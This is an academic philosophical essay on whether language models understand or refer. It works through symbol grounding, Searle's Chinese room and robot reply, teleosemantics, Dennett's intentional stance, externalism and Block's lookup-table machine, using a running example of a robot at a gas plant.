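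Søgaard also argues that language models have more than inferential semantics. A network trained on English represents words as points in a space, with related words close together, and a network trained separately on French does the same. The two arrangements are so similar that a program can line them up and produce a bilingual dictionary without anyone telling it that "chien" means "dog". Søgaard thinks this would be impossible if the models had learnt only how words relate to other words in their own language. He concludes that they have at least "weak" reference, meaning reference to a representation of the world rather than to the world itself.

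This is good evidence that the structure in a language model is far from arbitrary. It doesn't contradict Newman, because the program isn't free to choose any relations it likes. It has to match distances in one space with distances in the other, which limits the possible pairings, much as fixing the meaning of "feeds" left only one way to assign the three names. But a match between English and French doesn't show what either language is about. Someone who knew neither language could learn that "chien" goes with "dog" and still not know that both words refer to an animal.

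Matching words with pictures helps more, because cameras connect pictures to things. Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick in which language models saw only a few examples of how words apply to a simple world and could then match many other words to it. If this holds more widely, the octopus may already have most of what it needs, and somebody could teach it what many of its words refer to by showing it a few of the things on the islands.

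## Does understanding require contact with the world?

If somebody showed the octopus a coconut, one of its words would be connected to something besides other words. The psychologist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that symbols need connections like this to have any meaning of their own. Without them, he thought, a program's symbols are like the words in a book, which mean something only because readers understand them.

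### The Chinese-Chinese dictionary

Harnad asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each character you look up leads only to more characters. If Chinese is your second language, this is difficult but perhaps possible. People have deciphered ancient scripts with little more to go on, because they already had a first language and could guess what an ancient people was likely to write about. If Chinese is to be your first language, you have nothing to start from, and Harnad thought the task impossible. A computer that only manipulates symbols is in this position. He added that the whole of Chinese literature would help no more than the dictionary. If he is right, a model trained only on text has the same problem.

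Harnad thought grounding was a problem only for people who want to explain or build a mind. An automatic dictionary is useful even though its words mean nothing to it. But he expected ungrounded programs to make mistakes that revealed their lack of grounding. A program might describe a scene and answer questions about it sensibly, then turn out not to "know" that a telephone stays in the room after somebody hangs up and leaves. Telling it about telephones would only postpone the next such mistake. Current language models rarely make these mistakes, so text contains more about the world than Harnad expected. Still, he did not think good answers alone could show that a system's words had meanings of their own.

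Harnad's remedy starts from what people can do with horses. We can tell two horses apart and judge how alike they are. Harnad suggested that this requires only internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on our eyes, which he called iconic representations. These copies aren't enough to identify something as a horse rather than a mule or a donkey, because the shapes of all these animals blend into one another. A system has to filter the copies down to the features that reliably separate horses from whatever it might confuse them with, and Harnad called the result a categorical representation. He thought a neural network could learn one from examples, with somebody correcting its mistakes, and that the system could then attach the name "horse" to it.

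Most words don't need to be grounded this way. Somebody who has learnt to recognise horses and stripes, and then reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra the first time she saw one. The word "zebra" gets its grounding from the other two. Similarly, the Chinese dictionary becomes useful once you have learnt enough of its words in some other way.

Harnad accepted that an internal picture means nothing by itself, since the image in a camera is an image of a horse only to somebody who interprets it. He also thought the name "horse" means little until the system can combine it with other names into statements. But if a system could do all this, and could also pick out and describe everything its symbols refer to, he thought its symbols would have meanings of their own. He proposed the Total Turing Test, in which a machine has to deal with objects as people do, as well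 as talk about them.

### The man inside the robot

Searle had already heard a similar suggestion, which he called the robot reply. Its proponents imagined putting a computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it could walk about, hammer nails and eat. They held that the robot would understand, even if Schank's computer did not. Searle pointed out that they had conceded that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, since they added causal relations with the outside world. He was right, but Harnad could accept this, because he also thought that the Chinese room refuted purely symbolic theories of the mind.

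Searle then imagined himself inside the robot. As before, he receives Chinese symbols and hands others back according to his rules. Some of the symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs, but he doesn't know this and still understands nothing. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* says that, on Searle's view, the camera and microphones supply "just more Chinese". If the robot walked round the gas tank and came upon the fire next door, Searle would receive symbols, look them up and hand back others, and the robot would open the valve. He wouldn't know that there had been a fire or that he was in a robot.

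Searle's answer to the robot reply has the same weakness as his original argument, since the man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot is ignorant. Harnad's proposal raises a new difficulty for it, because his scheme has no separate set of symbols for the man to take over. The way the system handles the word "horse" depends partly on the visual features it has learnt. In Searle's robot, something turns the pictures into Chinese before they reach the man, and Harnad thought this conversion provided the grounding. If the man had to do it himself by looking at the pictures, he would soon discover which squiggle went with fires.

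Searle could reply that the man need not look at any pictures. A digital camera produces millions of numbers, and the man could do a neural network's arithmetic on them. Harnad conceded in a footnote that if a simulated network can do everything a real one can, networks are just a special kind of symbol system. The man could then take over everything except the light falling on the camera. So the dispute is about whether that causal connection to the world can give the symbols a meaning, even when the person who shuffles them doesn't know it exists.

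Harnad and Searle disagreed about this partly because they were asking different questions. Harnad wanted to know how a symbol could refer to horses without anyone interpreting it, while Searle wanted to know whether anybody in the system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers. Adding a camera doesn't obviously provide somebody who does. Harnad admitted that a system could pass all his tests with "no guarantee" that it had subjective meaning, but he thought we could never hope to get closer than that.

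### Causes and mistakes

Philosophers who have tried to explain the connection between a categorical representation and its object have found several problems, although Harnad called the connection purely causal and said it posed none.

One natural account of what internal states are about implies that they can never misrepresent anything. On this account, a state is about whatever causes it, much as smoke carries information about fire. Suppose the robot at the gas plant has an internal state, F, that comes on when its camera is pointed at flames. One evening the setting sun shines off a window and F comes on again. We would like to say that the robot has mistaken the reflection for a fire. But if F is about whatever causes it, then it is about reflections as well as fires, and the robot was right.

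Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. His solution was that one connection depends on the other. Reflections turn F on only because fires do, but fires would still turn F on if reflections didn't. F is therefore about fire, and turning on for a reflection is a mistake. But the robot's camera might not work this way. If fires and reflections both turn F on only because they are bright, orange and flickering, then by Fodor's test F is about bright, orange, flickering things.

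A fire gives off light, a sensor turns the light into a row of numbers, and the numbers affect F. The fire and the light are both causes of F, so the causal account also has to explain why F is about the fire and not the light.

A text-trained model makes both difficulties worse. The immediate cause of anything that happens inside it is always text. Fires cause people to write about fires, and some of that writing ends up in the training data, so the model has a causal connection of a sort with fires. But novelists write about fires that never happened, and people use the word in phrases like "fire sale" without referring to a fire. And if we trace the causes back past the text, we need a reason to stop at the fire rather than at the writer's keyboard or the match that started the fire.

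### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske tried to explain mistakes by looking at how the mistaken state came to exist. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in earlier animals. A heart that stops pumping has failed to perform its function, although it has broken no law of physics. If brain states have functions too, they can also fail, and one way they can fail is by misrepresenting something.

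Frogs have nerve cells that respond to small, dark, moving things and trigger a snap of the tongue. Millikan held that the signal is about food, because earlier frogs that had it caught enough flies to survive. On her account, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet has made a mistake. Dretske gave a larger role to learning within a single life. An animal's internal state may happen to carry information about something, and learning can then make that state control some behaviour because it carries that information.

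What F is about depends on the robot's past. Suppose its engineers showed it thousands of fires and false alarms, and strengthened whichever connections turned F on for the real fires. The robot then has F because F turned on for fires, so it is an error when F turns on for the reflection in the window. If the engineers had merely attached a camera to a model trained on text, the numbers from the camera would have no such history, and nothing in the model would have the function of detecting fires.

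A model trained only on text has a different history, in which training strengthened whatever helped it predict the next word. If it has to continue an article claiming that the moon landings were fake, it does best by producing another false sentence of the same sort, which is what its training selected it to do. By that standard, it makes a mistake only when it predicts the wrong words. On the selected-function account, it is therefore doubtful that any state in such a model is about fires or the moon.

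In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. Suppose the lightning copies the engineer instead, and the copy walks to the plant on the night of the fire and leaves the valve open. She has never learnt anything and has no ancestors, so if meaning depends on history, as this account holds, none of her thoughts are about tanks or fires, although she will say all the right things. Millikan accepts this conclusion, but it is hard to believe of somebody who has just prevented an explosion. If we say that the copy does understand, however, we have to give up the idea that meaning depends on history, and we again need another way to tell the robot's mistakes from its successes.

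### The two-bitser

Another worry about the robot is that the engineers decided what F was for. If F has its function only because they wanted a fire detector, its meaning looks derived, like that of the needle on the pressure gauge. Dennett accepted that meaning in machines is derived but denied that this sets them apart from us. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he described an American drinks machine that takes quarters. He called it the "two-bitser", because "two bits" is slang for 25 cents.

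Dennett described a drink machine that goes into a state he called Q when somebody puts in a quarter, and then lets the customer have a drink. A metal slug of the right size and weight also puts it into Q, and we say that the slug has fooled it. Suppose somebody ships the machine to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same size and weight as the American quarter, and the new owner wants it because it accepts quarter-balboas. Q now means that the customer has put in a quarter-balboa, and an American quarter fools the machine. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what Q means depends on what people use the machine for.

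Dennett argued that signals in living creatures can change meaning as Q did, so the change doesn't show that Q, unlike our thoughts, never had a meaning of its own. He imagined scientists moving some frogs to a zoo with no flies, where the keepers feed them by launching pellets past them. At first it seems right to say that the frogs take the pellets for flies. After some generations of living on pellets, it seems at least as right to say that the signal in a frog's eye is about pellets, even though a frog might have exactly the same nerve cells in both cases. The pellets have become what the signal is useful for, just as quarter-balboas became what Q was useful for in Panama.

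Dennett thought people were no different in this respect. Natural selection built our brains, as engineers build robots, and our thoughts get their meanings from what our brains were useful for. He concluded that our intentionality is derived too, and that nobody has the original kind that Searle thought computers lacked. He didn't think this made our thoughts less meaningful, so he saw no reason to consider a robot's derived meanings second-rate.

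Fodor objected that natural selection has no meanings to pass on. The owner of the drinks machine has beliefs about coins and wants to be paid, so Q can get its meaning from her. Natural selection has no beliefs or desires, even if we call it Mother Nature. The objection shows that Dennett used "derived" in two senses. Our thoughts may derive from natural selection in the sense that it produced the brains that have them. But they don't derive from it in the way the gauge needle's meaning derives from the people who read the gauge, since no one outside the frog has to interpret its signal. So Dennett hasn't shown that we lack original intentionality.

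But Fodor's objection doesn't support denying original intentionality to every machine. If a mindless process could produce it in frogs, perhaps training can produce it in networks. Engineers set up the training, but that alone doesn't make the result like Q. Parents and teachers deliberately shape what a child learns, and we don't conclude that the child's thoughts have meaning only because of them.

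Fodor also argued that natural selection can't determine exactly what a frog's signal is about. In a pond where nearly every small dark moving thing is a fly, frogs that snap at flies and frogs that snap at small dark things eat the same meals and have the same number of descendants. Dennett agreed, and said there is no precise fact about what the frog's signal means, or ultimately about what our own thoughts mean. Fodor thought there plainly is a fact about what he means by "horse", and that a theory that can't account for it must be wrong.

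Searle resisted any theory that puts people and simple machines on the same scale. The computer scientist John McCarthy had written that even a thermostat can be said to have beliefs. Searle asked his readers to think hard for one minute about what it would take for that to be true. A belief can be nervous or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and it isn't clear what those words would mean for a piece of metal on the wall. He acknowledged that he gave no argument for his claim that thermostats have no beliefs. Most of us agree with him, but a robot with a learnt fire detector is much less like a thermostat, and the claim that it has no beliefs would need an argument.

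### Borrowing words from other people

The accounts based on causes and functions apply to a single creature or machine, but people also get a great deal of meaning from one another. Hilary Putnam wrote in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because he was using the word of people who could tell the trees apart. Saul Kripke made a similar point about names in lectures in 1970. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from person to person. Someone at the end of the chain who has only heard that Richard Feynman was "a physicist or something" can still use the name to talk about Feynman.

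These arguments belong to externalism, the view that what a speaker's words refer to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. Putnam's best-known example is a distant planet whose lakes contain XYZ, a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have had the same thoughts running through their heads when they said "water". Putnam held that our ancestors were still talking about H₂O and theirs about XYZ, because those were the liquids each group had been drinking.

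*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), by Mandelkern and Linzen, applies this view to language models. For an externalist, reference requires the right kind of history, not beliefs about Feynman or experience of trees, which a model may lack. The text that goes into a model has that history, since people wrote "Feynman" in it to refer to Feynman. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this may be enough for the model's own words to refer, even if the model has no way to grasp the history. This is a good answer to the octopus story. The octopus can't pick out the coconut from a mango and a nail, but Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms even though he couldn't pick one out either.

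History does affect what a word or picture represents. Putnam also imagined an ant crawling across sand and leaving a line that happens to look like Winston Churchill. The ant has had nothing to do with Churchill, so the line isn't a picture of him. A model that prints "Churchill" does so because generations of people have used that name for that man. The same is true of a tape recorder that plays his name in one of his speeches. The name on the tape refers to him, but no one would say that the tape recorder understands it. Mandelkern and Linzen's conclusion could therefore be true, and we would still learn very little from it about understanding.

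Kripke also held that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. If she names her pet aardvark "Napoleon" because she likes the sound, she is talking about the aardvark, even though the chain of history leads back to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that language models have intentions of this kind.

*Language Models and Externalism* (Ostertag, 2025) offers a different objection, using work on contrastive explanation, which studies why one thing happened and not another, to argue that a word's history doesn't generally ground its reference. The past may explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to XYZ without explaining why it refers to anything. Similarly, the address on an envelope explains why a letter went to Leeds and not to Leicester, but not why anybody wrote it. If our words refer because of something about speakers,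 such as their intentions, a model needs that too, and having the same history won't supply it. Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, also reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, from an internalist position that gives more weight to what is inside the speaker.

If the robot says "fire", it may borrow the word's meaning from the community of English speakers, as a language model may. But F is not a word in any language, so no community can give it a meaning. It can only get one from what causes it or from what training selected it to do. A robot that talks could therefore have a word that refers to fire and a detector that responds to something else, such as bright orange things. Its engineers would still have to connect the two properly.

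### Vectors instead of symbols

Harnad was writing about programs that used word-like symbols, and he hoped that neural networks would connect those symbols to the world. Language models are neural networks, but they learn from text and represent words as vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that using vectors instead of symbols makes no difference on its own, because a network that has seen only text seems to relate numbers only to other numbers, as the older programs related symbols only to other symbols.

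Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of link that researchers call grounding. A model's representation of "dog" might be linked to images or movements, to other words, to what two speakers have agreed they are talking about, to a database of facts about dogs, or to dogs themselves. They argue that only the last, which they call referential grounding, avoids the circle of explaining symbols by other symbols, since the others connect one representation to another. This is a criticism of Harnad's solution, which connected words to sensory images, because we still have to explain how an image inside the system comes to be about a dog.

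Coelho Mollo and Millière make the point with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth. Suppose millions of people wear one, and engineers train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "football" to the look of a pitch and the feeling of a kick, but it would never have kicked anything. Like a language model, it would have learnt from records that people produced. The recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but Coelho Mollo and Millière regard that as a difference of degree.

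One might defend Harnad by pointing out that he described the link between a category and its object as the result of a history of behaviour towards that object. So he was thinking of a system that deals with real horses and learns from the results, which the sensorigraph network doesn't do. The thought experiment shows that sensory data is not enough, but it leaves open whether acting on the world would add something.

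In a summary on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say a state must meet two conditions to be about something in the world. It must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and it must have survived evolution, learning or training because it carried that information. Language models can meet the first condition through the people who wrote the text they are trained on. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can think about it because of what others have told us, and a model could be one more link in such a chain.

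The second requirement is harder to meet, since predicting the next word is a task about words. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for a way to meet it in the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question, partly by whether they are true. Engineers train a second network to predict these rankings and use it to adjust the model. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so if an internal state survives this training because it helps to produce true answers, its function concerns the world too. A false answer is then a failure, even if it is a very likely sequence of words.

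This is a clever use of the selected-function account, but the people ranking the answers can only reward what seems true to them. If they share a false belief about gas tanks, training will favour states that fit that belief. One could therefore say that the states have the function of winning approval, and that their connection to the truth is accidental. The same problem arose over whether the frog's state is about flies or small dark things. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state doesn't have to be reliable to be about something. Prey animals often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does them little harm, but their alarm is still about predators. This reply works if the approved answers were true often enough in training for their truth to explain why the states survived. Developers now also train models on mathematics and programming problems where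 a computer checks the answer. This removes human opinion from the judgement, but the problems are mostly about numbers and code rather than physical things such as gas tanks.

Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of the Brains Blog, raised the further difficulty that engineers also adjust an ordinary industrial controller until it behaves as they want. If selecting internal states for successful behaviour is enough to make them about the world, the controller's states should be about the temperature it controls. The relay at the gas plant might qualify too, since the electrician chose the switch because it closes at 5 bar. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer this, because they don't claim that a system with states about the world has a mind or understands anything. This restriction is sensible, but it means that their argument, even if it succeeds, shows only that a language model has something the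 relay may have too. The model also has a very large number of such states and can combine them.

They conclude that a camera or a robot body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. If engineers attach a language model to a robot, and the model only translates spoken commands into instructions for a separate control system, the body does not help the model's own states refer to anything. Some recent robots, such as those that use Google's Gemini Robotics models, are different. Their training combines images and language with the robot's own position and movements, and it favours states that help the robot act successfully. A state like F could develop in such a robot in the way that Dretske described for animals.

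Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a model's states might be about things people have no concept of, because its training selects for whatever helps with prediction or reward. If so, asking whether the model has the concept of a tank may be the wrong question, even if many of its states are about things in the world.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but argues that the problem is still unsolved.

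### Solving the problem or avoiding it

In December 2025 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and two colleagues argued that language models don't solve the grounding problem at all. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, compare two ways of getting from a question to a claim about the world. A person can consult what other people have written and interpret it. Or she can put her question to a model and interpret what comes out. They treat a claim as the set of possible worlds in which it is true, and write *h* for the situation of the person with the question. P_human(*h*) is the set of claims that an ideally careful person could draw from reliable written sources. P_AI(*h*) is the set of claims that a person would draw from the model's answer. The model's answer is sound if

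P_AI(*h*) ⊆ P_human(*h*),

which means that every claim in the answer is also one that the careful person could have reached. Any claim that fails this test is a hallucination.

Suppose the engineer asks how much pressure the tank can bear, and the only reliable source is a manual that gives 8 bar. If the model answers "8 bar", its answer is sound. If it answers "10 bar", it has hallucinated. Now suppose the manual has a misprint and the true figure is 10. "8 bar" is still a sound answer, although it is false, and "10 bar" is still a hallucination, although it is true. Floridi and colleagues accept this consequence because they are measuring whether the available human record supports an answer, not checking the answer directly against the tank.

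The engineer can also find out through experience. In Floridi and colleagues' diagram, an arrow labelled "experience" leads directly from people to the world, as when somebody sees that snow is white, but no such arrow leads from the model. They conclude that language models bypass the grounding problem by using text that people have already grounded, and that the models' apparent grasp of meaning derives from human experience and standards. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* similarly holds that any grounding in a language model will come from traces of human reference in language.

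Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that everything a text-trained model gets from the world comes through people, but they deny that this makes its meaning borrowed. In their view, the chain of testimony explains how the model's states come to be about something such as uranium, so it isn't a reason to think that they aren't. We also rely on other people's words when we talk about uranium, and our words are still about it.

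But the comparison with uranium is incomplete, because somebody who knows uranium only from books has handled other metals and felt heat. She can build on that experience, as Harnad's reader built "zebra" out of "horse" and "stripes". A model trained only on text learned about metals and heat from text too. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this complete dependence on other people is a substantial difference from living things. It need not prevent the model's words from referring, if reference can pass through a long enough chain of testimony, but it does affect what the model can do when the testimony is wrong.

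In the terms of the 1963 RAND symposium, a text-only model has descriptions of the pressure in a tank but no symptoms of it, such as the movement of a gauge needle. If the manual has a misprint, the model can notice a conflict with another manual, but if every copy contains the same error, the model has no way to discover it. The engineer could find the error by testing the tank. So could a robot with a suitable sensor, if it had been trained to interpret the readings, and it would not need to be made of the same material as the engineer.

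## Is there more to understanding than competence?

A robot that tested the tank, found the misprint in the manual and warned the plant would be doing much of what we expect of an engineer. One can still ask whether it understood anything or was merely very competent. Dennett thought this question rested on a mistake, because he believed that comprehension, his word for understanding, is made of competences.

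### Competence without comprehension

In 1868 a critic named MacKenzie complained that Darwin had put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of "Absolute Wisdom" as the maker of living things. Dennett, in *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), accepted the description and saw nothing wrong with it, since natural selection produced eyes and wings without understanding anything.

Dennett thought Turing had done the same for arithmetic. When computers were people, many of them had mathematics degrees, but the work didn't require them to know what arithmetic is. A circuit for adding two binary digits only has to output a 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and carry a 1 to the next column if both are. Engineers can combine parts about this simple into a machine that adds very long numbers, and no part needs to know what a number is.

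Animals also do clever things for reasons they don't know. A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing the other eggs out of the nest, but it doesn't need to know this. The larva of the caddis fly makes a food sieve that looks strikingly like a lobster trap, and the reasons for the two designs are similar. People who make lobster traps can explain most of those reasons, but no larva ever thought of them, and neither did natural selection, which has no mind.

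In remarks that Big Think published, Dennett says that comprehension is an effect of many competences. We usually assume the reverse, that competence comes from comprehension. He says this is why we send children to university, where we want them to acquire comprehension and expect the competences to follow.

*From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, one of Dennett's later books, compares a termite castle with Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona, the Sagrada Família. They look alike, but Gaudí planned his church and no termite has a plan. Yet Gaudí's brain was also made of cells that knew nothing about churches. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* objects that Dennett then has to explain how something so like a termite colony could plan anything. His answer was language and culture. A child who learns long division gets a method that other people invented, and she can use it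 before she understands why it works. With enough such methods, and practice in combining them, people can eventually plan churches.

Dennett asked why comprehension should be the "lone exception" among the abilities of living things, when the others are made of parts that understand nothing. He called Searle and Penrose "mind creationists" for resisting the idea that comprehension is made the same way. The label is unfair to Searle, who accepted that brains understand although their cells don't, and objected only to the claim that running a program is enough for understanding. Darwin and Turing show that a very skilful system can have parts that understand nothing, but it doesn't follow that every system with the right skills understands. To support that claim, Dennett relied on a theory of what it is to have beliefs.

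### The intentional stance

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) distinguished three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, we use a thing's materials and the laws of physics, as we would have to for an alarm clock pumped full of liquid helium. Normally we take the design stance, and predict that the clock will ring at seven because it is set for seven and clocks are designed to work that way.

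When we take the intentional stance toward something, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act sensibly on those beliefs and desires. A chess player who knows nothing about her computer's program can predict that it won't take her knight if it would then lose a rook. In the same way, a colleague who knows that the engineer has seen the fire can predict that she will leave the valve open.

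Dennett held that if we can reliably predict a great deal of a thing's behaviour in this way, it is a believer in the fullest sense. If he is right, there is no further question about whether the robot *really* believes there is a fire. Likewise, a system would really understand an instruction if we could predict what it did in a great many situations by treating it as something that understands.

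This can make belief sound like a convenient fiction. According to Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance*, the only issue for Dennett is whether the predictions succeed, not whether the system "really" has beliefs. But in *True Believers* he called belief a perfectly objective phenomenon and told a story about Martians to show why.

Dennett imagines Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict our movements from the behaviour of our particles. A Martian and a human both hear a woman on the telephone ask her husband to pick up some wine on his way home. The human predicts that a car will arrive and that somebody will get out with a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after an enormous calculation. In a passage that Lancaster University's *Instrumentalism 2* quotes, Dennett says that the human's prediction would look like magic to the Martian. The husband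 could have taken another road or gone to another shop, and the physics would have been quite different, but he would still have brought the wine. Dennett thought that beliefs and desires are patterns of this kind, which are real even though the Martian's physics leaves them out.

But the stance also works on things that few of us think have beliefs. Dennett applied it to thermostats, clams and apple trees, and an electrician once told him that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a limit in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 65 degrees and thinking that the switch will help, but a single mechanism explains everything it does, so the description adds nothing. An animal finds food in many ways, in response to many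 different sights and smells. We can't tell from its physiology what all these movements have in common, so we have to say that it is looking for food. By this test, the relay at the gas plant has no beliefs.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the design stance is enough for a hammer but not for a language model, because people hold conversations with the model. Yet we also talk this way about tools when they puzzle us, as with the chainsaw in *The Singleton Fallacy* that "doesn't want to start". Once we find the blocked fuel line, we no longer need to talk about what the chainsaw wants. But we would still want to talk about a husband's desire for wine even if we knew all about his brain. So the right test is whether attributing beliefs to a system would still help somebody who already knew how it worked. A user who finds it natural to talk to a model as if it had beliefs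 hasn't applied that test.

Dennett's theory also risks arguing in a circle, as *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory* explains. If we can identify beliefs only from the intentional stance, we can't explain taking that stance as believing that the system has beliefs. The theory needs an account of the person taking the stance that does not already assume she has beliefs.

### A machine that looks up its answers

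If understanding were just a matter of behaving in the right way, nothing could behave that way without understanding. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block described a machine that he thought would behave that way without understanding. Its programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour, and keep those in which the second speaker is sensible throughout. When an examiner types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and types the second sentence. After the examiner replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three sentences so far and types the fourth. It would pass any Turing test that lasted an hour, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster", since its programmers had thought of everything clever that it said.

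The list would be absurdly long. Suppose the typists use only 30 characters (the 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks) and type 1,000 characters between them, which is about 200 words. The number of possible strings is

30¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴⁷⁷.

Most of the possible strings are gibberish. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that each letter of ordinary English carries roughly one bit of information, which would leave about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, sensible strings. The machine also needs only one reply to each remark, so we can count only the variation in the examiner's 500 characters. That still leaves 2⁵⁰⁰, or about 10¹⁵⁰, cases to prepare for, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

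Block estimated that the table for an hour-long test would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, the computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) calculated a much larger number. He assumed that the examiner could type up to 500 characters at a time, mostly using the 10,000 most common words. A single remark could then take about 10³⁶⁷ forms, and the table for a test with fifty exchanges would need more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ entries.

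If such a machine is even conceivable, two systems could answer every question equally well although only one of them understood. Understanding would then depend partly on how a system produces its answers, as Block concluded. He compared his machine to Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones seems brilliant until we find out that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. Block ruled out only the kind of processing that his machine does, and allowed that Martians might be intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours.

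Taken literally, Dennett's theory would make Block's machine a believer, because the best way to predict what it will say is to ask what Aunt Bertha would say. A defender can reply that no such machine could exist. According to McDermott, Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot argue that this reply is enough unless Turing meant to define thinking, since a definition has to hold in every possible world, including those with room for the table. They say Turing claimed only that, in the actual world, a machine that does well in his game thinks. Block would have accepted much of this, because he was attacking a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and for that his machine only had to be logically possible.

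So behaviour can be good evidence of understanding even if understanding consists of something else. If a program that fits on a page answers a million multiplication problems correctly, it must be using a method rather than a table of answers, as the rulebook in the Chinese room would have to. For a similar reason, David Dowe and Alan Hájek proposed that a machine should have to pass the Turing test with a program of reasonable size. This would exclude Block's machine but not a language model, which is far too small to contain a table of conversations. But Block pointed out about a similar proposal that anyone who adds such a condition has agreed with him that what happens inside the machine matters.

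A small program might use a bag of tricks instead of a table. ELIZA looked for words such as "father" and asked, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Block thought that some stored conversations and many such tricks might do as well as most people in a long and boring test. McDermott answered that nobody had ever shown how. A program that could follow a conversation from one topic to another would have solved hard problems about language and knowledge, and it would be odd to call the solutions tricks.

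McDermott also doubted that the table would be as stupid as it seems. If scientists one day wrote a program that models a human mind, another program could automatically convert it into a table of all its possible replies, just as programmers sometimes store results in advance to speed up a calculation. McDermott argued that if the original program understood what people said to it, we can't simply assume that the table doesn't. He thought people dismiss the table because they look only at the simple part that searches it, much as Searle's critics thought he looked only at the man in the room.

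This shows that the table need not come from programmers who imagined every conversation. But looking up a stored result isn't the same as working it out again. If I multiply 17 by 24 on Monday and read the answer from my notes on Tuesday, I don't multiply anything on Tuesday. Similarly, something may have understood the examiner's question when the table was made, but it is hard to see what understands the question when the machine looks up the reply.

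### Zero, or a little?

Searle claimed that his understanding of German was poor but a computer's understanding was zero. Dennett thought understanding had no sharp boundary that could exclude the computer, and Big Think quotes him as saying there is "no principled line" above which we find true comprehension. A small child "sorta understands" her own sentence "Daddy is a doctor". She may know that he looks after people who are ill, but not that he had to pass exams.

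The lack of a sharp line doesn't show that computers understand a little. There is no sharp line between balding and bald either, yet some men have no hair at all. Searle thought computers were not on the scale, and said his adding machine was "not in that line of business". Dennett replied that as a machine's competence grows, it becomes less persuasive to say it has no comprehension at all. But his argument should persuade only people who already think comprehension is made of competences.

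It helps to ask what kind of understanding we mean. *Knowledge Versus Understanding* lists many kinds, including understanding another person, how a computer works, how to bake a cake, what a concept means, and why stealing is wrong. Somebody can be good at one of these and hopeless at another. The engineer may understand gas tanks perfectly and not understand her brother at all. A machine could perhaps understand why the valve should stay open without understanding why people are afraid of fire. The claim that a machine's understanding is "zero" covers every kind, so it needs more support than a machine's failure at one of them.

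Dennett was more cautious about attributing understanding than his talk of thermostats might suggest. In a discussion of animal minds, Dennett (2018) recommended that researchers start from the null hypothesis that animals lack human-level comprehension, and keep it until the evidence counts against it. We could treat machines the same way, but we would need to know what would count as evidence of comprehension.

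### The marks of understanding

Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, have tried to say what somebody who understands can do that others can't. Suppose the engineer tells a trainee that the valve should stay open during a fire because closing it would trap the expanding gas. If he believes her, he knows why it should stay open. But he may only be able to repeat what she said. Philosophers often say that what he lacks is a "grasp" of the explanation. Alison Hills, whose account *Knowledge Versus Understanding* follows, describes this as having the link between the reason and the conclusion under "cognitive control". Somebody who has it can do several things:

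- She can explain in her own words why the valve should stay open, and can follow another person's explanation.
- She can apply the same reasoning to a new case, such as a sealed gas bottle in a burning van.
- She can say what would happen if things were different. If the tank had a second outlet, it might be safe to close the valve, unless the second outlet was blocked.
- She can notice mistakes. If a new manual said to close every valve in a fire, she would see that something was wrong with it, and she could catch the same mistake in her own reasoning.

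Hills mentions the first two abilities. The third is central to the work of James Woodward, who thinks of an explanation as what lets us answer what-if questions. The fourth should follow from the others, since a person who can work out what ought to happen can compare it with someone else's prediction.

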